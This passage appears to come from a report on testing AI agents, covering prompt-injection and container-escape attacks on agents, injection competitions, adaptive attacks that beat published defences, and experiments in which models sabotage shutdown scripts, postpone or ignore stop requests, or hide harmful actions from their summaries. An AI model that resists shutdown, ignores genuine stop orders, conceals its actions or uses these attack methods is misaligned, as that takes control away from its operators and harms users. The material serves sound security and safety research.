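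The testers then map the system. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, recommends listing every agent, tool, data source and outside input. It also recommends checking that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise a tester can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

The testers attacked the GitHub assistant by planting instructions in issues, formatted so that the agent could read them but a human reviewer could not see them. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. When an attempt failed, the assistant's reply gave enough detail to help with the next one, and a real attacker could have practised on their own repository. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands have little-known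 features that start other programs. The testers used these features to connect the assistant's container (the isolated environment it ran in) to a server they controlled. Through that connection, they could reach stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant. Someone with permission only to report a bug could therefore have run programs on the provider's machines.

Testers also have to prove that an attack had an effect, and the agent's own account is poor evidence. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) asked an agent running on the model Grok 2 to fetch a page from an internal address that didn't exist, and it replied with an invented page. In another test, the same agent wrote and ran code to query a cloud provider's internal service, which could have exposed credentials. That attack failed only because the test machine was not in the provider's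 cloud. A grader who read only the replies might have recorded the invented page as a breach and the failed query as harmless.

OWASP recommends that a test report include the steps to reproduce each attack and the share of runs in which it worked. A finding is more severe if the agent acts without approval, or if the effect outlasts the session, spreads to other agents or cannot be undone. OWASP also counts any threat the testers did not cover as a finding, which lets readers distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that nobody tried.

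The IBM team disclosed the faults and asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed that a user who tags an issue consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent", although the user could not see the hidden instructions. They had also relied on the monitoring on their existing cloud. It raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, so detection, the first step in stopping the agent, would have failed.

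The last step is to repair the faults and attack again. OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live system. If the retest only replays the original attack, a system can pass after a very narrow repair. For instance, at least two of the GitHub assistant's approved commands could start other programs, so removing one would have blocked a replayed attack but left the weakness in place.

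### The routes that a full test covers

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten kinds of risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a longer guide to red teaming agents, written jointly with an OWASP project (Huang, lead author, 2025). The guide sorts the work into 12 categories and gives test steps for each. The table draws on both lists and on OWASP's testing guide.

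| Route | What an attacker does | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Asks the agent to break its rules, either outright or gradually over many turns | Whether the rules hold late in a long conversation as well as at the start |
| Retrieved content | Plants instructions in a web page, file, email or database entry | Whether the planted text reaches the agent, and whether the agent then acts on it |
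| Memory | Plants false information that the agent stores and uses later | Whether one session can affect another, and whether operators can restore a clean state |
| Tools and their descriptions | Supplies a tampered tool, or a tool whose text tries to redirect the agent's use of other tools | Whether the agent follows one tool's instructions about another |
| Permissions | Uses the agent's access for something unrelated to its task | Whether temporary access ends when the task does |
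| Messages between agents | Forges or alters messages, or takes over one agent to direct the rest | Whether agents verify who sent a message, and how far the damage spreads |
| Human approvers | Creates urgency or confusion, or sends too many requests to read | Whether approvals that work on a quiet day still work under pressure |
| Logs and alerts | Suppresses or alters the record of what the agent did | Whether the agent can change its own logs, and whether alerts still arrive |

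Several routes need tests at more than one point. OWASP recommends sending forbidden tool calls straight to the software that should refuse them, bypassing the model. This test will show whether the only barrier is an instruction in the model's prompt. A test through the model might miss that problem because the model happened to follow the instruction. For retrieved content, testers should add a document through the same process as real documents. Pasting the text into the prompt would skip the indexing and filtering, which would make a failed attack hard to explain.

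Some attack routes are better documented than others. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for six of their ten risks, including planted instructions, misused tools and poisoned memory, but none for forged messages between agents or failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Testers can copy known attacks on the better-documented routes but have to invent attacks on the others, so a test that finds no weakness in those is harder to interpret.

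A penetration test can also target the kill switch. Huang's steps include suppressing alerts, cutting the channel between an agent and its human supervisors, sending control signals from someone without authority, and checking that revoked permissions are gone. The tester also disables a service the agent depends on and times the switch to the fallback. Huang leaves ranking risks and repairing faults to other guides, and notes that some of the methods are emerging practice and not yet established standards.

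A design flaw can expose an agent and its kill switch to the same attack. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. By default, its main session ran outside any sandbox with the user's privileges, and it could edit its own program and settings. An attacker who planted an instruction in a file or web page could in theory make the agent turn off its own security features. A stop setting kept in the same place would be just as exposed. Eykholt and colleagues attribute the weakness to letting an agent act as the user, not to a bug that a patch would remove.

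### Estimating how often attacks succeed

The IBM tests prove that certain failures can occur, but estimating how often they occur takes many attempts by many people. Zou and colleagues collected such attempts through the public competition described in the previous section, which ran for a month in spring 2025 with nearly 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants tried to make agents leak confidential information, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions, all with simulated tools. Software judged the attempts, and experts from government AI institutes were available to rule on appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

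Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates count user sessions, which probably explains why they exceed the 3.4% success rate for individual attempts. Participants chose their own methods and the scenarios differed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Even so, a tester who only types into the chat is likely to miss the more effective method of attack.

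In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action and also had to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for any urgent emails, and a planted message causes the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most users see only the summary, so they would have no reason to stop the agent.

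Over about three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used text-based tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which used transcripts of real work, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

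The headline rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because they count only the attempts that also passed the check on the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% passed, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. An operator with another way to detect the action would care more about the 2% than the 0.5%.

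Other features of the design push the measured rates up or down. Participants saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters. Real attackers would usually know less and face more obstacles. But each attack had only one turn to work, and the judges scored only the attempts that participants submitted.

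Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the rates are averages over all participants, and a skilled attacker could do better. The models in both competitions are now about a year old or older, so the figures are better evidence about how to test agents than about how current agents would perform.

### Skill, effort and borrowed attacks

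A few people had a large influence on the second competition. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and each of the four that covered the most scenarios had a single author. The most successful family presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without the participant who wrote it, the measured rates for some models might have been noticeably lower.

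For every model, the number of successes also grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks. Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the retry formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. The prizes were also small, at about $172,000 and $40,000 for the two competitions, or some 10 to 15 cents per attempt. An attacker who expected to steal far more could justify more effort.

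How much a test can reveal depends partly on which models its attacks have already beaten. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a company tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones, a good result is therefore very little evidence that the model is secure.

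Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern, and noted that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Neither competition found a strong relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so choosing a more capable model is not a reliable defense.

Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who helped analyse the second competition, argue in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such events help buyers compare the risks of different models. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the measured attack success rates. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models drew a similar number of attackers. But each attack ran only once per model, and when the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Some attacks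 that failed the first time would presumably have worked on a second try.

### Attacks made for the target

In earlier work, CAISI measured how much a result can depend on whether the attacks suit the model. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent comes across planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's built-in attacks.

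CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces. Their success on the held-back tasks shows that they exploited the model and not some peculiarity of the tasks used to develop them.

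The CAISI team also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the smaller rise shows that attacks worked much less often on some tasks than on others. The average also combines tasks that differ greatly in potential harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which often succeeded, was to download and run a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. NIST therefore recommends reporting results for each task.

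Defences, like models, can look strong because they were tested against weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some add instructions that remind the model of its real task, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate program to detect suspicious text or check for signs of tampering. The original researchers had generally tested them with a fixed list of attacks, or with standard attack software not adjusted to the defence.

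Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In the automated versions, software tries a batch of attacks on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. They succeeded somewhat less often, 71% of the time, against a detector called PIGuard.

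Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they could often succeed without knowing. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The automated search beat it 95% of the time with full information about the design and 76% of the time with none, so keeping the design secret would have reduced the success rate without making the system safe.

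Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively found a successful attack in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants because hundreds of them worked on the problem, but it shows that attacks can exist even when an automated search finds none.

These results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a system will fare against an attacker who studies it. They are weaker evidence about what will happen to a typical company, because the researchers deliberately allowed large amounts of computing and, in some tests, let the search use the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. They acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. In their view, the best result a test can give is that a serious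 effort to break the defence failed. A report of a clean result therefore needs to describe that effort, including who attacked, for how long, with what information and whether they could adapt.

### The model and the system around it

Both competitions compared models, but the software around a model can matter as much. Nguyen and Husain built the same simulated university information system on AutoGen and CrewAI, two software frameworks for building groups of agents. Each version had seven agents, which handled matters such as course registration and student finances, and the researchers ran them on five different models in turn. They tried 13 requests on every combination of framework and model, for a total of 130 cases. The requests were meant to make the agents reveal internal instructions, reach restricted network addresses, misuse code execution or manipulate database queries.

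The agents refused 52.3% of the requests on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI. Nguyen and Husain suggest that agents refused more often on AutoGen because they hand the whole conversation to one another, so each can see the original request. On CrewAI, a coordinator passes on subtasks, and an agent may see only a harmless-looking fragment. This explanation is plausible, but the frameworks differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of this difference. Grok 2 alone accounted for 6 of the 14 additional successes on CrewAI.

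The ranking of models is much less reliable. Nova Pro came first with 12 refusals out of 26, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 came last with 10 each. The researchers included one legitimate query among the 13 requests to check that normal access worked, but counted an answer to it as a successful attack. Without that query, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 have 10 refusals out of 24 and move ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which have 9. The overall refusal rate barely changes, from 41.5% to 40.8%. Each case was also run only once, so differences of one or two refusals are too small to support a ranking.

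The definition of success also affects the figures. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the forbidden action, even if an outside safeguard then blocked it. That is a fair measure of the agent's behaviour, but a company that wants to know whether an attacker could have stolen anything would need to count blocked attempts separately.

Some weaknesses lie outside the model, so a test of the model alone would miss them. On the agent-building platform that the IBM team tested, the model recognised a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. But the platform also had a debugging page where users could run their own code directly, so even a model that always refused to run unsafe code would not have protected it. Once inside the container, the testers found that it could connect freely to the internet, held sensitive internal information and kept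 files from earlier sessions.

A model-only test can therefore overstate an agent's vulnerability by leaving out filters and permission checks that would have blocked some attacks, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It can also understate the vulnerability by leaving out faults in the surrounding software that would have let other attacks through. It also provides little evidence about whether an attack can be stopped, because a program that an attacker starts through an agent may keep running after the agent stops, like the queued job in the coding example.

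### Automated and continuous testing

The results of a penetration test apply to the system as it was on the day of the test, and any later change to the model, prompts or tools can reopen a weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends continuous red teaming that covers whole workflows and the links between agents. OWASP recommends testing at least before each deployment and regularly reviewing the set of attacks. Few organisations could afford to pay experts to run these tests by hand every week.

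In an automated test, software sends each attack to the system and checks whether it caused the intended harm, for example by searching the output for a secret or looking for a change in a database. The software can repeat every attack many times, which a person would find tedious, to measure how often it succeeds. It can also reword or reformat attacks to see whether a filter recognises only the original version. Automated tests are especially good at finding out whether an old fault has come back.

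Automated tests are less useful for finding new attacks than for repeating known ones. A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train their models on it, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to keep holding competitions with new scenarios because such sets go out of date quickly. Adaptive software helps, but participants in Nasr and colleagues' study found attacks that it missed. OWASP cautions that resistance to reworded attacks mainly stops attackers who make little effort, and should not reassure anyone when the possible harm is severe.

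Testing tools also differ in which parts of an agent they can reach. PyRIT, an open-source program from Microsoft, can hold long conversations with a model and score the replies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT does not natively run agents or call tools, and it can't confirm that the surrounding system enforces its rules. A company could therefore run PyRIT regularly without ever testing whether revoking an agent's credentials works.

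Automated grading adds its own errors. Many tests use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues found that such graders can be fooled in the same ways as the models they grade. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand. Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code, which is more dependable, to check for the harmful action in most scenarios. They used a language model to judge whether the reply concealed the action. They chose the pass mark from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

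An organisation could reasonably run automated tests after every change and bring in skilled human testers less often, for instance when it gives an agent a new kind of access. It can then add each successful attack the testers find to the automated tests. Nasr and colleagues advise giving the testers full details of the defences, since a real attacker may eventually learn them.

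## Experiments on whether agents stop when told to

An agent can fail to stop even without an attacker, because it is in the middle of a job. Researchers have tested for this in two ways. Some put the shutdown mechanism where the agent can reach it and watch whether the agent interferes with it. Others send the agent a stop request and record what it does next.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

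The best-known experiments of the first kind come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran them in 2025 and published them in a journal in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. A model worked in a sandbox on a short series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one, and was supposed to submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, the model received a warning that requesting another would shut the machine down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown program. The researchers counted a trial as resistance only if the interference worked.

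*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, summarises the results. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. The models that resisted included Grok 4, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs under one version of the instructions.

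BlueDot published a small replication by a participant in a one-week project. Using Palisade's code and the same instructions, the participant found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. The difference from Palisade's result is unsurprising given the small sample, and the replication makes it unlikely that the original result was due to one laboratory's set-up.

Most models also became more likely to resist shutdown when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, a standing instruction that is meant to outrank anything the user types. Developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt, but doing so with this rule would have made resistance more likely in most of the models tested.

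### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

The models in these experiments had conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Palisade's first results with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which argues that this conflict explains the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. They rebuilt the environment from Palisade's transcripts and varied the instructions they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro.

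| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown moved to after the answers were in | 100% |

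The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The replication on BlueDot's site used similar wording in Palisade's environment, and o4-mini went from resisting shutdown in 15 of 100 runs to resisting in none.

The 7% in the first row is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted any action other than immediately triggering the shutdown as a failure. Many of these were attempts to submit the answers early or save the work, which Palisade would not have counted as failures. In some, the model misunderstood how to comply. It sometimes did nothing, apparently because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so the researchers added an instruction to keep going.

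Gemini's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. When the model did not comply after an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that treats a shutdown message as part of a puzzle may behave differently when a real operator wants it to stop.

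The explanation fits less well with Palisade's results after it clarified its instructions. One version, which is hard to call ambiguous, told models that they must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this reduced resistance in most models, but o3 and Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. The DeepMind researchers had tested an earlier set of Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the DeepMind prompts, which suggests that small differences in wording matter a great deal. But they did not test Grok 4, so nobody knows whether their wording would have worked on the most resistant model.

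Palisade favors the explanation that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks, teaches some of them to put finishing the task ahead of following instructions carefully. It says confirming this will take more work. The explanation is compatible with much of the DeepMind result, since a model with this habit would resist most when its instructions didn't clearly rule out resistance.

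A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that clear instructions may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. The commenter argued that the model still recognises that staying on helps it finish almost any task, and that developers cannot write an explicit rule against every harmful action that would help. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a motive to finish the particular task from a general tendency to stay running. The motive to finish the task could explain the experiment's results on its own, so the researcher no longer counts them as evidence of the general tendency.

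I.e., the dispute is about motive, and an operator can draw a practical conclusion without settling it.

Whether these models stopped depended on a sentence someone had to write before the emergency. The DeepMind researchers accept that this is a real danger but class it as an accident risk, not as evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

The results firmly establish that some models can sabotage a shutdown, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would do so at work, because the rate for a single model ranged from nearly all runs to none depending on the wording. Perez contrasts the highest laboratory figures with a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. The models in Palisade's tests are also more than a year old.

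### Requests that arrive during a job

Most stop requests involve no mechanism that the agent could sabotage, so it can only stop or carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, run a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and workload. After the first or second command, the agent received a message to stop at once and issue no more commands. The message appeared in the conversation in half of the 40 trials and at the end of a command's output in the other half.

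Neither model stopped in any trial. They ran an average of about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. When the stop request was in the command output, the agents never mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but finished the work first, so a test that checked only whether they had noticed the request would have given them a perfect score.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same server, so the result does not hold for all models. In another test, with simulated tools, it stopped in all 20 trials, while five other models each stopped in five or fewer. The jobs were short, and Munirathinam notes that an agent with two harmless commands left may be finishing the job rather than defying the request. That distinction would matter less if the remaining commands could do damage.

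An agent also has a good reason to ignore a stop request in a command's output, since the request could be a prompt injection. Munirathinam's test can't distinguish an agent that is too committed to its task from one that is properly suspicious of the request.

### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

The experiments by Biyani and colleagues, described earlier, address this problem by giving the agent a way to check who sent the request. Their method, ShutdownMod, cuts off a record of an agent at work, inserts a stop request and asks a model to continue. Any such record will do, so the researchers don't have to invent a scenario.

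They drew 50 records from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The six stop requests were:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production incident that needed the agent's computing resources
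- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, with an order to stop

With seven models and ten positions in each record, this made 63,000 planned trials.

Each request carried a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The agent knew in advance which key belonged to its trusted operator. It could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check the signature. In the two benchmarks, it had one more chance to decide after a check. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. The software recorded any commands the agent proposed but did not run them.

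| Model | SWE-bench non-compliance | Terminal-Bench non-compliance | SWE-chat non-compliance | Terminal-Bench replies that clearly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
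| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

Every model failed to comply at least once. Most failed far less often than the models in Palisade's experiments, but these models are newer, the requests are signed and the tasks are different, so the comparison does not show that newer models are safer. A model's failure rate on one kind of task also did not reliably predict its rate on another. Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, though the two benchmarks also used different interfaces and scoring rules.

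In some replies, the agent neither stopped nor continued the task. These replies were empty or in a form the software could not interpret, and Biyani and colleagues did not count them as non-compliance, which is why the last column of the table adds up differently from the others. An operator waiting for an agent to stop would probably want to count them. Counting them would raise DeepSeek's failure rate on Terminal-Bench from 8.5% to 28.5%, and Fable 5's from zero to 6.1%. On SWE-chat, only Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly stopped every time. Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 also had non-compliance rates of zero, but each gave some unclear replies.

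### Which requests failed, and the reasons agents gave

The request that agents disobeyed most often was the budget warning on SWE-bench, the scheduled shutdown on Terminal-Bench and the plain instruction to stop on SWE-chat. On all three, they disobeyed task cancellations least often, perhaps because cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it. An organisation that tests only one wording could easily miss others that its agent disobeys more often. For example, Qwen disobeyed 27.5% of production-incident requests on Terminal-Bench but only 2.3% of cancellations.

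The effect of timing was just as uneven. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, and agents said more often in later responses that the work was nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. Qwen accounted for much of that fall, because it was far more likely to call a request suspicious near the start. On SWE-chat, the rate barely changed.

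A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses the command to postpone | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
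| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Some agents treated an order to stop as a reason to hurry. After a budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others agreed to stop but used the wrong command, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes misunderstood how to accept a shutdown in the DeepMind tests. Using the wrong command accounts for nearly half of the failures on plain stop requests in SWE-chat, almost all of which came from Qwen. A simpler stop command might fix these failures without changing the model's priorities.

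The reasons agents give are weak evidence of what caused their behaviour. A few agents said that the signature was invalid, although the harness never returned that verdict. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Most non-compliant agents on the two benchmarks issued the next command without saying that they were refusing, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

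Agents sometimes failed to comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had verified the signature, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat figure is high partly because agents checked most of the requests there. As a share of all verified requests, non-compliance was about 1.1% on SWE-chat, 0.9% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-bench. Most of the non-compliant responses to verified requests on SWE-chat were postponements. In some of those, the agent probably meant to stop, but other cases were clear choices to continue. For example, Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

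### Without a signature check

Biyani and colleagues also tested the six requests as plain text on the two benchmarks, with no signature and no trusted operator. Each model gave about 300 responses per benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi K3, and from zero to 23.0% for Fable 5.

These increases are somewhat overstated, because in the runs without signatures, every reply in which the model did not clearly stop was counted as non-compliance. If the same rule is applied to the signed runs, signatures raise Qwen's compliance rate from 26.1% to 47.5%, Kimi's from 5.9% to 29.1% and Fable 5's from 6.1% to 23.0%. DeepSeek's falls from 28.5% to 6.7%, perhaps because the signed version required a more complicated reply. Signatures still seem to help most models, but an elaborate stop procedure can itself cause failures.

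The budget warning was the least effective unsigned request. Agents failed to stop after 20.6% of these warnings on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 failed to stop after 70%. The order from a human overseer worked best, with failure rates of 0.9% on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench.

In a separate run, the researchers gave 19 models only a plain instruction to stop, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to stop at most 10% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed 44% of the time and the small model Qwen 3.5 9B failed 78% of the time. These figures are rough, since DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 8% of the time in this run but 18% in the main unsigned run, which used the same wording and benchmark.

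### Obeying too little and obeying too much

An agent that obeys every stop request will never ignore a genuine one, but anyone can stop it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative control to a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's.

Biyani and colleagues measured false stops by planting the human overseer's order to stop in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents that stopped failed the test. The table compares these results with those for genuine unsigned requests.

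| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, all six wordings | Genuine overseer requests not obeyed | Planted overseer requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

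Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request's source trade off two failures, obeying planted requests and not obeying genuine ones. The first and last columns support this, since the three models that most often obeyed planted requests were among the four that most often obeyed genuine ones. Only DeepSeek had fairly low rates of both failures.

The trade-off looks milder when genuine and planted requests use the same wording. Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the genuine overseer requests and only one of the 32 planted ones, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek also did fairly well on both. These agents may have used the request's location to tell the two apart, because genuine requests arrived as messages and planted ones were inside files. The samples are small, with 50 genuine overseer requests per model. The overseer's order was the most effective of the six genuine requests, so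 the other wordings might have caused fewer false stops.

How much of each failure to accept depends on what is at stake. Suppose an agent receives g genuine requests and f forged ones, and that ignoring a genuine request costs M while a false stop costs F. The expected loss is

g × M × (share of genuine requests ignored) + f × F × (share of forged requests obeyed)

With the overseer wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored no genuine stop requests and obeyed 81% of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored 18% and obeyed none. Gemini would be the better choice only if gM were more than about 4.5 times fF. Missing one genuine stop may be much worse than many interruptions if the agent can move money, but a false stop may be the greater danger if it keeps a hospital's systems running. An attacker controls f and can keep sending forged requests until one works.

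A signature could in principle reduce both failures, because it gives the agent better information instead of making it more or less obedient. ShutdownMod does not show whether this works, because the researchers tested planted requests only without signatures. The benefit would also depend on agents checking the signatures. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol verified only 6.9% of signed requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.8%, yet both nearly always stopped, so a forged message that merely claimed to be signed might stop them too. Biyani and colleagues also did not try refining the forgeries, as attackers could.

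If the harness checked the signature and ended the process itself, the stop would be enforced and would not depend on the agent's judgement. The harness would still need to verify that the request was genuine. Munirathinam built a check that ended the agent's loop whenever a stop marker appeared in a tool's output. It worked in all 120 trials, but anyone able to write that marker into the output could have triggered it.

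### How much the trials looked like tests

Because evaluation awareness could have affected the results, Biyani and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation.

| Source | Average score before the stop request | Average score with the stop exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.920 | 0.948 |
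| Terminal-Bench | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The benchmark records looked like tests even before the request arrived. The developer sessions looked much more natural, but adding the stop exchange nearly doubled their test-likeness score, which suggests that the request and its signature procedure made them look like tests. The score was lower when the request came late in a session (0.74) than when it came early (0.85), possibly because the judges had seen more ordinary work before a late request.

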